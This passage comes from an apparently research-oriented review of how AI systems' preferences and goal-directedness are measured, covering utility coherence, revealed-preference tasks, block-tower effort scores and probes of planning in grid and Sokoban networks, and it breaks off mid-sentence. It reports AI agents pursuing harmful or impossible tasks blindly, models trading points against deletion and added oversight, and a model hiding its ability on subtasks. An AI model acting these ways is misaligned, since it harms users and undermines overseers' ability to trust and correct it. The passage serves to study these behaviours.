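The 95 per cent confidence interval for the preferred outcome is 48.7 to 53.6 per cent, which is consistent with no effect or a small one. Neither a wider gap in utility nor letting the models reason before writing essays increased the effect. The models could have done better, because the appeal for effort had easily beaten the ordinary prompt, while entries written for preferred outcomes were no better than those written under that prompt.

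This experiment resembles outcome devaluation in rats, but the rat has eaten the food, while the language model has only read about a sponsor and may not treat the offer as real. Mentioning harmful causes made the writing worse, which partly addresses this objection because it shows that describing consequences can affect the work. However, developers train models to resist harmful requests, so the wording alone may have triggered that training. The appeal for effort is also an instruction, and the improvement it produced shows that the models can write better, not that they have a motive to.

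Other evidence is mixed. According to Zhou and Ackerman, Slama and colleagues found that models' preferences matched their donation advice and which requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on task performance. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) fitted preferences to models' answers to direct questions, then used them to predict choices in the final round of games, when a player has no later moves to plan for. The predictions were most consistently wrong about the model's own monetary payoff.

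### Models that must do the task they choose

*AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) used real tasks instead of hypothetical outcomes. Each of 20 models chose between two tasks and then had to do the one it chose. This brings the test closer to those in economics, which infer preferences from what shoppers actually buy.

One experiment had models choose between two versions of the same task, one with twice as many items as the other. Some tasks were tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically or converting temperatures, and others were creative, such as inventing metaphors or crossword clues. At the same output length, models usually chose the shorter version more often for tedious tasks than for creative ones. Wang and colleagues call this "tedium aversion". The difference increased with capability. The correlation was 0.83 among the nine models that always reason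 before answering. Among the nine that never do, it was 0.58 and could be due to chance.

The contrast with creative tasks shows that the models were not simply saving words, but it does not show that they were avoiding tedium. A model trained to give correct answers might choose the shorter list because sorting 160 words offers many chances to make a definite mistake. Creative tasks carry less of this risk, since a metaphor can be dull without being wrong.

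In another experiment, models chose which of two questions to answer, and tended to avoid questions whose honest answer the asker would not welcome. The estimated penalty was 310 Elo points, which means that models would choose an otherwise similar question about 86 per cent of the time. Nearly every model's favourites were questions that the researchers had written to fit essays that models produced when free to write anything. Wang and colleagues describe this as a preference for "leisure", but it may also mean that a model picks the question whose answer it is already most likely to produce.

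The measure of intransitivity was the share of cycles among all sets of three questions for which all three comparisons were available. More capable models tended to have lower cycle rates (correlation −0.67).

Some of these cycles came from the order of the options. When choosing between work tasks, Llama 3.3 70B favoured whichever task came first by 964 Elo points, which means it would pick the first of two equally attractive tasks at odds of 257 to 1. If a model always picks the first option and the experimenter randomises the order, its choices look random and about a quarter of the triplets are cycles.

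Excluding models with strong position biases weakened the correlation only slightly for questions, to −0.60, but weakened it to −0.25 for work tasks, where it was no longer statistically significant. Wang and colleagues prefer to include every model, because a model that chooses by position is incoherent whatever the cause. That is reasonable for measuring coherence, but a declining tendency to pick the first option is poor evidence that capable models have better-organised goals.

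### Better versions of the same outcome

A model whose preferences show very few cycles among 500 unrelated outcomes may still have inconsistencies that nobody has looked for. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) took outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list and wrote three weaker and three stronger versions of each, forming seven-step "ladders". They checked the ladders with a second model and human reviewers and kept 100. They then compared every step with 30 other statements, 20 times each.

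If a model prefers a small increase in religious freedom to a new public library, it should also prefer a larger increase to the library, provided it agrees that the larger increase is better. More generally, a coherent model that prefers one outcome to an alternative should also prefer any outcome it considers better to that same alternative.

On average, only 59.5 per cent of the seven-point curves met this standard, with a range from 10.1 to 80.1 per cent across models. Yet when Ajayi and colleagues asked the models to compare two steps of the same ladder directly, the models picked the better one about 97 per cent of the time. Their choices did not always follow that ordering when the alternative was something else.

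The standard is strict, because a single lost choice out of 20 can create a dip. Results were more favourable on weaker tests. A statistically reliable trend appeared in 77 per cent of the curves, and for about 95 per cent of ladders, a step's position helped to predict new choices. The models therefore responded to how good the outcomes were, but not consistently enough to preserve the full order.

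Coherence did not rise steadily with model size. Within the GPT-5.4 family, the smallest model met the strict standard 25.3 per cent of the time, the middle one 54.1 per cent and the largest 41.3 per cent. When the models reasoned before answering, the figures rose to 58.2, 74.3 and 58.6 per cent respectively.

### When a model may decline to choose

A test that accepts only "A" or "B" gives a model no option for indifference. Mazeika and colleagues argue that models express indifference by giving the same letter whichever outcome comes first. Averaging over both orders then counts each outcome as chosen 50 per cent of the time. This averaging made the fitted utilities much better at predicting the models' other choices, which supports their interpretation.

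Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, let models answer that they were indifferent between outcomes. They report that some of Mazeika and colleagues' high-level findings then failed to replicate. In separate tests with opinion surveys, they reversed the order of the answer scale or asked for a number instead of the full text of the answer. These changes often shifted a model's answers by more than the typical difference between countries' answers.

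Mazeika and colleagues had also tested rewording, and found that GPT-4o's utilities stayed highly correlated across seven languages, different labels for the options, typing errors, and prompts embedded in software logs. These results are compatible with Khan and colleagues' if a model has a stable ranking but forcing it to choose makes small differences look like firm preferences.

Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, show how much the answer format can matter. They asked 24 models to rank 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, both by comparing them in the abstract and by choosing between actions in 3,000 dilemmas. When the models could answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends" to the abstract questions, they did so at least 48 per cent of the time, and some did so almost always.

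Excluding these neutral answers made the abstract ranking better at predicting forced choices in the dilemmas. For one large Llama model, the correlation between the two rankings rose from about 0.2 to 0.7. But when models could also answer the dilemmas neutrally, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many of them, because they made too few firm choices to produce a reliable ranking. An experimenter could therefore report close agreement or none for the same model, depending on which answers the test allowed.

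### Points against deletion

Another way to measure a preference is to test what a model will give up for it. In *Beyond Mimicry*, Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025) had eight models play a game in which they picked 1, 2 or 3 and received that many points. The prompt set the goal of maximising points. In five versions, picking 3 also carried a penalty, such as shutdown, deletion or more human oversight, with an intensity from 0 to 10. In a sixth, picking 2 earned free time.

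A model that weighs points against deletion should pick 3 when the threat is mild and switch away from it as the threat grows. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did this in the deletion scenario, with a switching point of about 4.5. But only five of the 48 combinations of model and scenario showed a clear gradual or sudden switch, and 26 showed no trade-off.

The models might have avoided deletion only to keep earning points. The researchers therefore repeated the test and told the models it was the final round, which should have removed that reason. The results did not fit a simple strategy of maximising points.

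Mikaelson and colleagues take the rarity of clear trade-offs as evidence that current models lack unified preferences, but a model can pursue a goal consistently without making trade-offs. In some scenarios, several models picked 3 at every intensity, which is perfectly consistent with the only goal in the prompt. Their indifference to deletion or free time is evidence against a goal of self-preservation or leisure, but they could still have other goals.

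### Goals, echoes and formats

The format explains part of the apparent coherence, but probably not all of it. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict which tasks two models would choose. They found a direction in the models' internal activity that tracked their preferences across many prompts. In one of the models, pushing the activity along this direction changed its choices. If the preferences were only an accident of wording, they would be unlikely to share a single internal cause across so many situations.

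The same experiment makes it harder to say whose preferences these are. A model playing an evil character had preferences roughly opposite to those of the helpful assistant, yet the probe trained on the assistant could also predict and steer the evil character's choices. The model seems to use some of the same machinery to rank options in both roles, while the character influences which options rank highly. A utility function fitted to the assistant's answers may therefore not describe the model in another role.

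The rankings may also reflect human writing. Mazeika and colleagues found that the utilities of larger models resemble one another, and they suspect this is because the models' training text overlaps. Ajayi and colleagues found that choices were most coherent on saving lives and species, where people mostly agree, and least coherent on religion and personal freedom, where people disagree. They also tested a model trained only to predict text, which did worst on the strict standard, though its choices still tended to favour better outcomes.

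*Mimicry without understanding* (2026) uses a design that could show whether a model's preference echoes text or has another source. The experimenters invent two currencies of equal value, tell a model that people prefer one of them, and test whether the model comes to prefer it too. They also reverse which currency is described as popular. Because the currencies are fictional, a preference that follows the description must come from the text. The experimenters can then make the popular currency the worse choice.

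Mazeika and colleagues would reply that values learned from text can still be values. This seems right, since people also learn many of their values from others. Where a ranking came from matters less for detecting agency than whether it guides what the system does. The ranking clearly guides further choices between options, including choices of real tasks, as Wang and colleagues show. There is much less evidence that it makes a model work toward an outcome.

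### Consistent choice without pursuit

A program that always picks the outcome whose description comes first alphabetically would never produce a preference cycle. A utility function would predict all of its choices, and the program would pick the same outcome whichever option was presented first. But it would do nothing to bring any of those outcomes about, so consistent choice is not sufficient for having a goal.

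A system can pursue goals without having consistent preferences between described outcomes. A chess program can pursue checkmate against many different defenses and have no preference between a horse and a kayak. A bacterium climbs a chemical gradient without comparing descriptions of places. Even a system that does compare outcomes might pursue a few goals consistently and choose at random about everything else, as the neutral answers in *Mind the Gap* suggest some models might. Fitting one utility function to all its choices would then miss those goals or make them hard to distinguish from accidental preferences.

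The assumption that a choice expresses a motive comes from human behaviour. A person who chooses a horse over a kayak usually expects to get the horse and would be disappointed with the kayak. When a language model answers "A" to a question with options A and B, that answer may only be the most likely next text. Having the model carry out the task it chose helps, but it doesn't show that the task matters to the model, and behaviour alone can't determine what the model values.

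The options also reflect human concerns. Receiving a kayak makes sense for something with a body and property, and an unfamiliar system may not divide the world into jobs, nationalities and leisure. The Thurstonian model also uses an account of error designed for people, who make most of their mistakes when options are nearly equal. Llama's bias toward the first option follows a different pattern, and researchers could detect it only because they knew that text has an order.

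### A test without descriptions

A system without language would have to experience the outcomes. Suppose an experimenter wants to know what a small robot prefers among ten conditions, such as warmth, darkness or a charging point. The robot must be able to tell the conditions apart. Before it can choose between two of them, it must also try both available actions and learn which condition each one brings.

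Ten conditions make 45 pairs and 120 sets of three. If the robot chooses 21 times for each pair, the experiment takes 945 choices and no pair can tie. Random choices would produce cycles in about 30 of the 120 sets. The experimenter should also swap the actions that lead to the two conditions in each pair and let the robot relearn them. Otherwise, a robot that always turns left will seem to prefer whatever is on the left.

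A system's needs may change during the test. A robot with a low battery may choose the charger over warmth, then warmth once it has charged. These choices could form a cycle even if the robot is pursuing a single goal, such as staying in working order. The experimenter could start every trial with the same battery level, but may not know which internal conditions to reset in an unfamiliar system.

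The experimenter would then put an obstacle, such as a heavy door, in front of each condition and measure how hard the robot pushes. If the robot always chooses warmth over darkness but pushes no harder to reach warmth than to reach darkness, it has the same gap between preference and effort that Zhou and Ackerman found in language models.

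## Language models building block towers: separating effort from ability

A robot that pushes weakly at a heavy door may have a weak motor, or it may not be trying to reach what is behind the door. Few of the earlier tests can distinguish these cases. MEG, for instance, gives a clumsy system a low score even if the system does everything it can.

In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues measure ability first and then ask how much of it a model uses. They define goal-directedness as the "propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal". Their score is

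GD = (actual result − random result) / (full-ability result − random result)

Each result is an average over many attempts. A score of 1 means the model used all of its measured ability, and 0 means it did no better than chance. A negative score means it did worse than chance, and a score above 1 means the testers underestimated its ability.

Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two of four blocks. The blocks are between 5 and 10 cm high, with every height equally likely, so two blocks picked at random average 15.0 cm in total. Someone who knew the exact heights would average 17.0 cm. If the model would average 16.8 cm by making full use of its measuring ability, but its towers average 16.2 cm, it scores (16.2 − 15.0) / (16.8 − 15.0) = 0.67. Another model might measure so badly that it would average only 15.9 cm even with full use of its ability. If its towers do average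 15.9 cm, it scores 1, although they are shorter than the first model's.

### Noisy blocks and simulated towers

The model acts through text commands and can measure any block as often as it likes. Each reading has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 per cent of the block's height. If two blocks are 8 and 9 cm high, one reading of each puts them in the wrong order about 20 per cent of the time. Averaging four readings of each cuts this to about 5 per cent.

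To find out how well a model can measure, the researchers gave it a separate subtask with no tower to build, in which it only had to state the height of one block. They then simulated a builder with the same measuring ability:

1. Take the true heights of the blocks from one of the model's tower-building runs.
2. Add to each height an error drawn at random from those the model made in the subtask.
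3. Choose the two blocks that now seem tallest, and record their true combined height.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times and take the average.

Four blocks have true heights of 9.0, 8.0, 7.6 and 6.0 cm. With errors of +0.1, −0.3, +0.4 and 0 cm, the simulated builder's estimates are 9.1, 7.7, 8.0 and 6.0 cm. It picks the first and third blocks because they have the highest estimates, and its tower is 16.6 cm tall instead of the 17.0 cm it would get from the first and second.

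Everitt and colleagues used four main tasks, with three, four or five blocks and 30 runs for each number.

| Task | What the model has to do | Abilities tested separately |
|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | Build the tallest two-block tower from noisy readings | Estimating heights |
| Cognitive effort | Divide blocks of known height into two towers, with the lower one as high as possible | Listing, evaluating and choosing arrangements |
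| Plan and execute | Do the same, and also build the towers | The same three, plus building a given arrangement |
| Combined | Do all of this without knowing the heights | All five |

Five blocks can form two towers in only 15 ways, so a model could check them all. In the building tasks, one action in five was replaced by a random one, and one status update in five came with an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia.

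### Where the models fell short

No model clearly reached full goal-directedness on information gathering or the combined task, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash fell short by so little that the gap could be due to chance. In a short post titled *GDM paper*, the AI safety researcher Thomas Kwa put these two models above 95 per cent and GPT-4 above 70 per cent. Kwa considers the test nearly saturated, which means it could not show whether later models are more goal-directed than Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

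A model's score depended on more than its task performance. No model was perfect at planning and executing, but the two leading models scored very high on it because they built towers about as well as their separate abilities predicted. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building a given arrangement in isolation but did no better than the others on the full task, so they scored lower.

Every model took fewer readings per block when measuring was only the first step of a larger task. In one such run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once and wrote that it should probably take several readings, but it built a suboptimal tower without taking more.

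Taking fewer readings is not always a fault, though. In another run, the same model measured four blocks once each, then took three more readings of only the two that seemed tallest, and built the best possible tower. The score depends on the tower's height, so it doesn't penalise the model for skipping unnecessary readings, as a count of readings would.

Long conversations could also have made the models less accurate. To check this, the researchers led the Gemini models through the subtasks one by one in a single conversation. The models generally did better than when they had to organise the same work themselves, so conversation length doesn't explain the whole shortfall.

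The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. Apart from the Gemini models, the order was also similar in a test where a 15-block tower collapsed partway up and the model could rebuild it or give up. This suggests a fairly stable property of the models, at least in games with blocks.

Prompts had a modest effect. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse, but even with encouragement they fell well short of its predicted best. *Motivation in Large Language Models* (Nahum, Sklar and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, none newer than Gemini 2.0 Flash, and found that discouraging prompts reliably reduced effort and quality, while encouraging ones had mixed effects. One discouraging prompt told the model that there was no point in trying hard, which it could have interpreted as an instruction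 to write less.

### Do newer models gather enough information?

Everitt and colleagues tested their models in March and April 2025. They left out reasoning models because these often invented the environment's replies. Nobody seems to have rerun the block towers on current models, but later work on other tasks is relevant to the shortfall in information gathering.

*Read and Ignore* (2026) reports an example from simulated public-service work. When agents had to write a summary, they produced a document in 86.0 per cent of runs but read the files they were supposed to summarise in only 50.0 per cent. When agents had no set task, they read those files in 96.9 per cent of runs, so an inability to open the files probably doesn't explain the lower rate.

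Other results are more favourable or harder to interpret. In *LiveMACE* (2026), which tests agents in changing markets, four models including GPT-5.4 scored between 0.81 and 0.91 for gathering enough information, but did so inefficiently. *LifePlanner* (2026) found that agents often made decisions before they had all the necessary evidence, or used up their searches without finding it. It attributes much of this to vague queries. An agent that doesn't know how to search can look much like one that doesn't bother, and neither benchmark measures the ability to search separately.

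### Pursuing a goal blindly

A system can also pursue a goal when it should stop. In *Just Do It!?*, Shayegani, Hines and colleagues (2025) studied computer-use agents, models that operate a desktop computer with a mouse and keyboard. They define *blind goal-directedness* as a tendency to pursue the user's goal regardless of whether it is feasible, safe or sensible in context.

The 90 tasks fall into three equal groups. In the first, the context makes an otherwise harmless request harmful, such as posting the contents of a file that turns out to contain a death threat. In the second, the instructions leave out information and the agent guesses it. The third group's tasks contain a contradiction or an impossibility, such as reserving 20,000 gigabytes on a 54-gigabyte disk. A second language model read each agent's reasoning and actions, then judged whether the agent had intended the undesirable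 action and whether it had completed it.

| Model | Intended it | Completed it |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95.5% | 57.7% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 88.8% | 17.7% |
| GPT-5 | 85.5% | 45.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65.5% | 35.5% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 63.3% | 38.9% |
| Average of all nine models | 80.8% | 41.3% |

The two columns again separate what a system pursues from what it can do. Llama looks the safest if one counts only completed actions, but it had one of the highest rates of intention and usually failed to do what it intended.

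These figures do not show how often agents behave this way in ordinary use, because the researchers refined the tasks in pilot runs until the tasks reliably produced the behaviour. A prompt telling Claude Opus 4 to consider the context and reflect before each step reduced its rate of intention from 63.3 to 21.1 per cent. But the problem persisted in later models. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (Ding, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) found that Claude 4.5 Sonnet caused harm in at least one of three runs on 73.0 per cent of 300 tasks with harmless instructions.

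### Systematic and random errors

If a model falls short of its goal, repeating the task can show whether it fails in the same way each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, split a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

The *bias* is the distance between the model's average answer and the target, and the *variance* is how widely its answers scatter around their own average. *Error-incoherence* is the variance divided by the total error.

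Suppose a block is 9 cm high. A model that always answers 8 has a bias of 1 and no variance, so its error-incoherence is 0. A model that is equally likely to answer 8 or 10 has the same average squared error, 1, but all of it is variance, so its error-incoherence is 1. A model that is equally likely to answer 8 or 9 has a squared bias of 0.25 and a variance of 0.25, so its error-incoherence is 0.5. Averaging four independent answers from this last model would cut the variance to a quarter but leave the bias unchanged, so error-incoherence would fall to 0.2.

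Hägele and colleagues took at least 30 samples per question from models including Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini, on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of their errors that was random. Harder questions take longer, but that doesn't fully explain the result, because among answers to the same question, the longer ones also had a larger random share of errors, with similar accuracy. Larger models' errors were less random on easy questions, while on the hardest ones the random share tended to stay level or rise with model size.

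The paper concludes that advanced AI systems are more likely to fail inconsistently than to fail by steadily pursuing a wrong goal. In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, LessWrong user RobertM objected that bias can come from a lack of ability as well as from a different goal. RobertM added that a rock, or a broken model with only one output, would count as perfectly coherent. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author of the paper, replied that the measure is undefined for a rock until someone specifies an objective. This is correct, but it doesn't answer the objection about ability. If the target is 18 degrees, a broken thermostat that always outputs 20 has an error-incoherence of 0, but its consistent error isn't evidence that it has a goal.

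### Three scores for the same task

One of Shayegani and colleagues' tasks shows how much the three measures can differ. A user asks an agent to run the script that tidies a folder, but the folder contains two scripts. Suppose one tidies the files and the other deletes them, and success counts as 1 and failure as 0. An agent that picks a script at random then succeeds half the time. The first two agents below could always tell the scripts apart by reading them, while the third could do so only nine times in ten.

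| What the agent does | Blind pursuit | GD | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always runs the deleting script without reading either | Every run | −1 | 0 |
| Runs one at random without reading either | Every run | 0 | 0.5 |
| Reads both and picks correctly nine times in ten | Never | 1 | 0.9 |

The first agent is as blindly goal-directed as possible, but it has the lowest GD because acting without looking does not reliably tidy the folder. The third uses its full ability, but nearly all of its error is random. A safety team could therefore draw the opposite conclusion about an agent if it reads "goal-directedness" in the wrong sense.

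### Assumptions taken from people

Everitt and colleagues drew on tests of human motivation, in which people keep working for shrinking rewards or try to solve anagrams that may have no solution. Persistence is evidence of motivation in people because effort tires them. A language model may keep measuring a block only because repeated text makes further repetition likely, and the researchers saw weaker models get stuck in such loops. Nahum and colleagues asked models how motivated they were, and the answers correlated moderately with the quality of the work (about 0.33 to 0.41). But their answers also indicated high motivation for volunteering at an animal shelter, which a text-only system can't do, so the answers may partly reflect what people say about such work.

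The score also assumes that a model puts more effort into a small task than a large one. A model that took only one reading per block in both would make the same errors in each. The simulation would then predict the towers the model actually built, and the model would score 1 despite its low effort in both. A model that deliberately hid its ability in the subtasks would also appear to be doing its best.

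People also chose the subtasks, and assumed that the abilities add up. The simulation allows small errors to accumulate but leaves out the ability to coordinate the steps. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of failures in language-model agents, found that agents which get most individual steps right often fail the whole task. Everitt and colleagues read the transcripts and found that the models nearly always understood how the steps fitted together, though on three of the four tasks they first needed a hint that their first arrangement might not be the best. Leading a model through the steps also does some of the coordinating for it. Part of the measured lack of effort may therefore be a lack of ability that no subtask tested.

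The formula doesn't require language. An experimenter could test a rat's sense of smell and its running speed separately, then predict how quickly it should find food in a maze. But in an unfamiliar architecture, sensing, planning and acting may not be separate abilities, and the experimenter may have no way to make the system do one without the others.

Finally, the tester supplies the goal. A low score shows that a model did not fully pursue tall towers, but the model may have been pursuing something else. Everitt and colleagues note that developers may have trained their models to keep answers short and finish promptly, which conflicts with taking many readings. An experimenter could test this explanation by adding a command that returns the average of 20 readings at once. If the model used the command and built towers as tall as its ability allowed, the earlier shortfall probably came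 from a tendency to keep the exchange short.

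## Navigation and puzzle-solving networks: looking for goals and plans inside

A model that measures its blocks too few times when building a tower may lack some ability, or it may be pursuing something other than a tall tower. Its behaviour often fits both explanations, so some researchers look inside the network for a goal or a plan to reach one. They have mostly studied navigation and puzzles, where a plan is easy to define.

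### Reading and changing internal activity

As a neural network processes an input, each of its layers produces a list of numbers called activations. A *probe* is a small classifier trained to read specific information from these activations. The researcher picks a concept, such as the direction the system will move next, records the activations in thousands of situations, and labels each record with the correct answer. The probe then learns to predict the label from the activations.

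A *linear* probe has a list of weights w for each possible answer. It multiplies each weight by the matching activation in g, adds up the results, and picks the answer with the highest total. Suppose g is (0.5, 2), the weights for "left" are (2, 0), and the weights for "right" are (0, 1). "Left" scores 2 × 0.5 = 1 and "right" scores 1 × 2 = 2, so the probe picks "right".

An accurate probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. A thermostat's display may show the room's temperature, and someone watching it could predict when the heater will come on. But if no wire runs from the display to the heater, changing the digits won't affect the heater. A large probe can also compute an answer that the network never computes.

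To test whether the network uses the information, the researcher changes the activations and watches the behaviour. Adding the "left" weights to g gives (2.5, 2), so "left" now scores 5 and "right" still scores 2. If the network then goes left instead of right, these activations influence its choice. Another method, *activation patching*, copies activations recorded on one input into the network while it processes a different one.

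### A language model crossing a grid

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal and colleagues used both kinds of method on GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The model received a grid as text and chose one move at a time towards a goal square. The grids ranged in size from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares, and in layout from open floors to mazes.

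The model saw the whole grid at every step, so its mistakes could not come from poor memory or exploration. The researchers had first tried hiding part of the grid, but the model kept returning to places it had already visited, as did the more capable GPT-5.1. Rotating or mirroring the fully visible grid, or swapping the start and the goal, did not significantly change the model's performance.

Other grids contained a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. The researchers then removed the door, which made the key useless, and still instructed the model to take as few steps as possible. It picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs anyway, and 75 per cent of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. When two equally short paths led to the goal and the key lay on one of them, the model collected it 67 per cent of the time.

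Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model associates keys with progress in games, and that this association competes with the instruction. There is only weak evidence that the key is a second goal. The 75 per cent and 17 per cent figures partly measure the same behaviour, because a detour to the key consists of moves towards it. The prompt also explained how keys open doors, even when there was no door, so the model may have misapplied that rule. Replacing the key with an object described in the prompt as worthless would help separate these explanations.

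### The model's map and its plans

The researchers then recorded the model's activity at the last three tokens (units of text) before it began to reason. They trained a probe to use this activity and the coordinates of one square to classify what the square held: the model, the goal, a wall or open floor. Applying the probe to every square produces a decoded map.

On 11-by-11 grids, a linear probe identified 39 per cent of the squares correctly, and a larger, non-linear probe identified 76 per cent. The larger probe found the goal in 83 to 99 per cent of cases, depending on grid size, but it also labelled several neighbouring squares as the goal. Its best guess at the goal's location was less than two squares off on average, even on the largest grids. The prompt contains the entire map, so the result shows that an approximate copy of the map is still present when reasoning starts. After reasoning,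 the probe's accuracy fell from 75 to 60 per cent.

Another decoder predicted up to ten future moves at once. It got the next move right 41.5 per cent of the time using the model's activity from before reasoning, and 66.5 per cent using activity from afterwards. For sequences of five or more moves, the activity from before reasoning gave better predictions, with all five correct in 7.3 per cent of cases. Arghal and colleagues conclude that reasoning shifts the model's activity from the wider layout towards the immediate choice.

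Paths often continue in a straight line, so random guessing, which would get five moves right only 0.1 per cent of the time, is too weak a baseline. If 70 per cent of moves repeat the previous one, a decoder that guessed the first direction at random and then kept repeating it would get all five right about 6 per cent of the time (0.25 × 0.7⁴). The longer decoded plans may therefore contain little more than a direction.

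The figure for the next move, by contrast, understates what the network contains. The decoder misses the move a third of the time, but the model has usually settled on one by the end of its reasoning, so the information must be available somewhere. A failure to decode information is therefore poor evidence that the network lacks it.

Arghal and colleagues tested whether the model acts on its own map by comparing its moves with the best moves on the decoded map. On average, 82.5 per cent of its moves were optimal on the decoded map. Of the moves that were mistakes on the true grid, 57.9 per cent were correct on the decoded one. They infer that many failures come from an inaccurate picture of the grid, not from a lack of goal-directedness.

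This is a promising way to separate a system's goal from its information, which MEG cannot do. But some moves fit the true grid and not the decoded map. Judging from the figures, about 13 in 100 moves on the 15-by-15 grids were right only on the decoded map, and another 13 were right only on the true grid. On the 7-by-7 grids, about 1 in 100 were right only on the decoded map and 9 only on the true grid. If the model acted on the decoded map, moves that are right only on the true grid should be rare. The researchers attribute these moves to the method of picking a single position from a blurred map. Allowing several candidate positions accounted for more of the moves, but it also lets more moves count as correct.

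Patching did not show that the model uses the map either. On 7-by-7 grids, the researchers moved the goal or the model's position so that the best move changed, then copied activity between the two versions. They tried copying three different layers, one at a time, and the move never changed in 456 attempts. Copying every layer at once did change the move, but only at the tokens that describe the grid or just before the answer. Copying there is nearly the same as giving the model the other grid or the other answer. The decoded map may be a by-product, like the thermostat's display. The researchers favour another explanation, that the model spreads the information over so many layers that changing one is not enough.

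### Plans in networks that play Sokoban

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets in a walled grid. The player cannot pull, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that learned the game by trial and error, without being given a world model or a planning procedure. The network runs three rounds of computation before each move and carries its activity over to the next move. Each of its three layers holds 32 numbers for every square of the board.

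The researchers looked for two concepts at each square: the direction from which the player will next step onto it, and the direction in which the player will next push a box off it. Either value is "never" if the event doesn't happen again. The researchers took the labels from what the network later did. A probe for one concept has 32 × 5 = 160 weights, too few to solve the puzzle itself, and it did far better than a probe given only the raw board. When the researchers held the player still for five moves, the decoded plan became more accurate over the extra rounds of computation.

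They then tried to replace the network's plan. They built levels in which the player, or a box, could take a short route or a long one. Without intervention, the network took the short route. The researchers added the weights for "never" to the squares on the short route, and the weights for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. They counted an intervention as successful only if the network solved the level by the long route. As a control, they added random weights of similar size.

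| Layer changed | Player, probe's weights | Player, random weights | Box, probe's weights | Box, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Second | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Third | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random changes worked surprisingly often, perhaps because disturbing the short route leaves only the long one. This control therefore matters as much as the main success rate, and the gap between the two is large in most rows.

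In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues tested a similar network on difficult standard levels. They used a more precise change, the smallest that raises the probe's score to a chosen value. The F1 score in this table is high only when a probe finds most cases and raises few false alarms.

| What the probe predicts | F1 score | Changes that altered the action as intended |
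|---|---|---|
| Direction of each box | 86.4 | 49.3% |
| Direction of the player | 72.3 | 7.1% |
| Next box to move | 74.2 | 5.5% |
| Next target to fill | 54.3 | 4.6% |

A probe can therefore predict the player's path quite well from activity that has little influence on that path. The figure for boxes is an average over all directions, including some that would trap a box against a wall, which the network tended not to follow. The success rate rises to 82.5 per cent if the intervention has to work for only one of the three alternative directions. When the researchers forced a poor plan on the network and then stopped interfering, it usually formed a better one and followed it. This resembles the correction that Powers looked for when he disturbed a controlled variable.

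Decoded plans can also explain behaviour that looks aimless. At the start of some levels, the player walks in a circle without touching a box, even though every step reduces the reward. Making the network pause for six steps first removed about 75 per cent of these early circles, and the decoded plan improved faster during circling than at other times. The network seems to circle to gain time to compute. A score based only on behaviour would penalise the circling.

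### Following the plan without a probe

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) inspected all 96 of the network's channels without using probes. Each layer has 32 numbers for each square of the board, and a channel is one of those numbers taken across all the squares. In 59 of the channels, activity on a square indicated where a box or the player would go from there.

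Erasing what these 59 channels had carried over from earlier steps cut the share of levels solved by 57.6 per cent. Erasing the other 37 cut it by 10.5 per cent, and erasing a random 37 of the 59 cut it by 41.3 per cent. Changing the channels for the player's movement redirected the player 53.2 per cent of the time, against 20.7 per cent for the earlier probe. Taufeeque and colleagues argue that the probes had also given weight to channels that merely vary along with the plan.

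The weights between channels show how the plan forms. Some weights extend a path one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Walls produce negative values that travel back along a path and erase it. Where two paths compete, the stronger suppresses the weaker. When the researchers removed the weights that cause this suppression, both paths stayed active.

The network's goal is harder to locate than its plan. Each step reduced the network's reward by 0.1 in training, but the path channels do not record path length. The network reliably takes short paths without storing a preference for them, because short paths are the first to connect a box to a target. The 2024 study also looked for a stored value for each plan and did not find one. The 2025 study treats the path channels as a rough value function and concludes that the network is a "mesa-optimizer", a trained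 system that pursues goals through internal reasoning. The two studies agree more about the plan than about how the network evaluates it.

The plans may be so much clearer here than in GPT-OSS-20B because the tasks differ. The language model received a new description of the grid before every move and could undo most mistakes, so it could reach the goal by choosing a sensible next step each time. A Sokoban player who does that will soon push a box into a corner, where it can't be moved out again.

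### Classifiers trained on sparse and dense rewards

The Sokoban probes depend on concepts specific to the game. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, wanted a classifier for goal-directedness in general. They reasoned that a *sparse* reward, which comes in only a few states, requires a system to look far ahead, while a *dense* reward gives it guidance almost everywhere. They trained systems on both kinds and had a classifier learn to tell the results apart. If both kinds are equally common and the classifier gives a policy π a probability p of coming from the sparse group, its goal-directedness is

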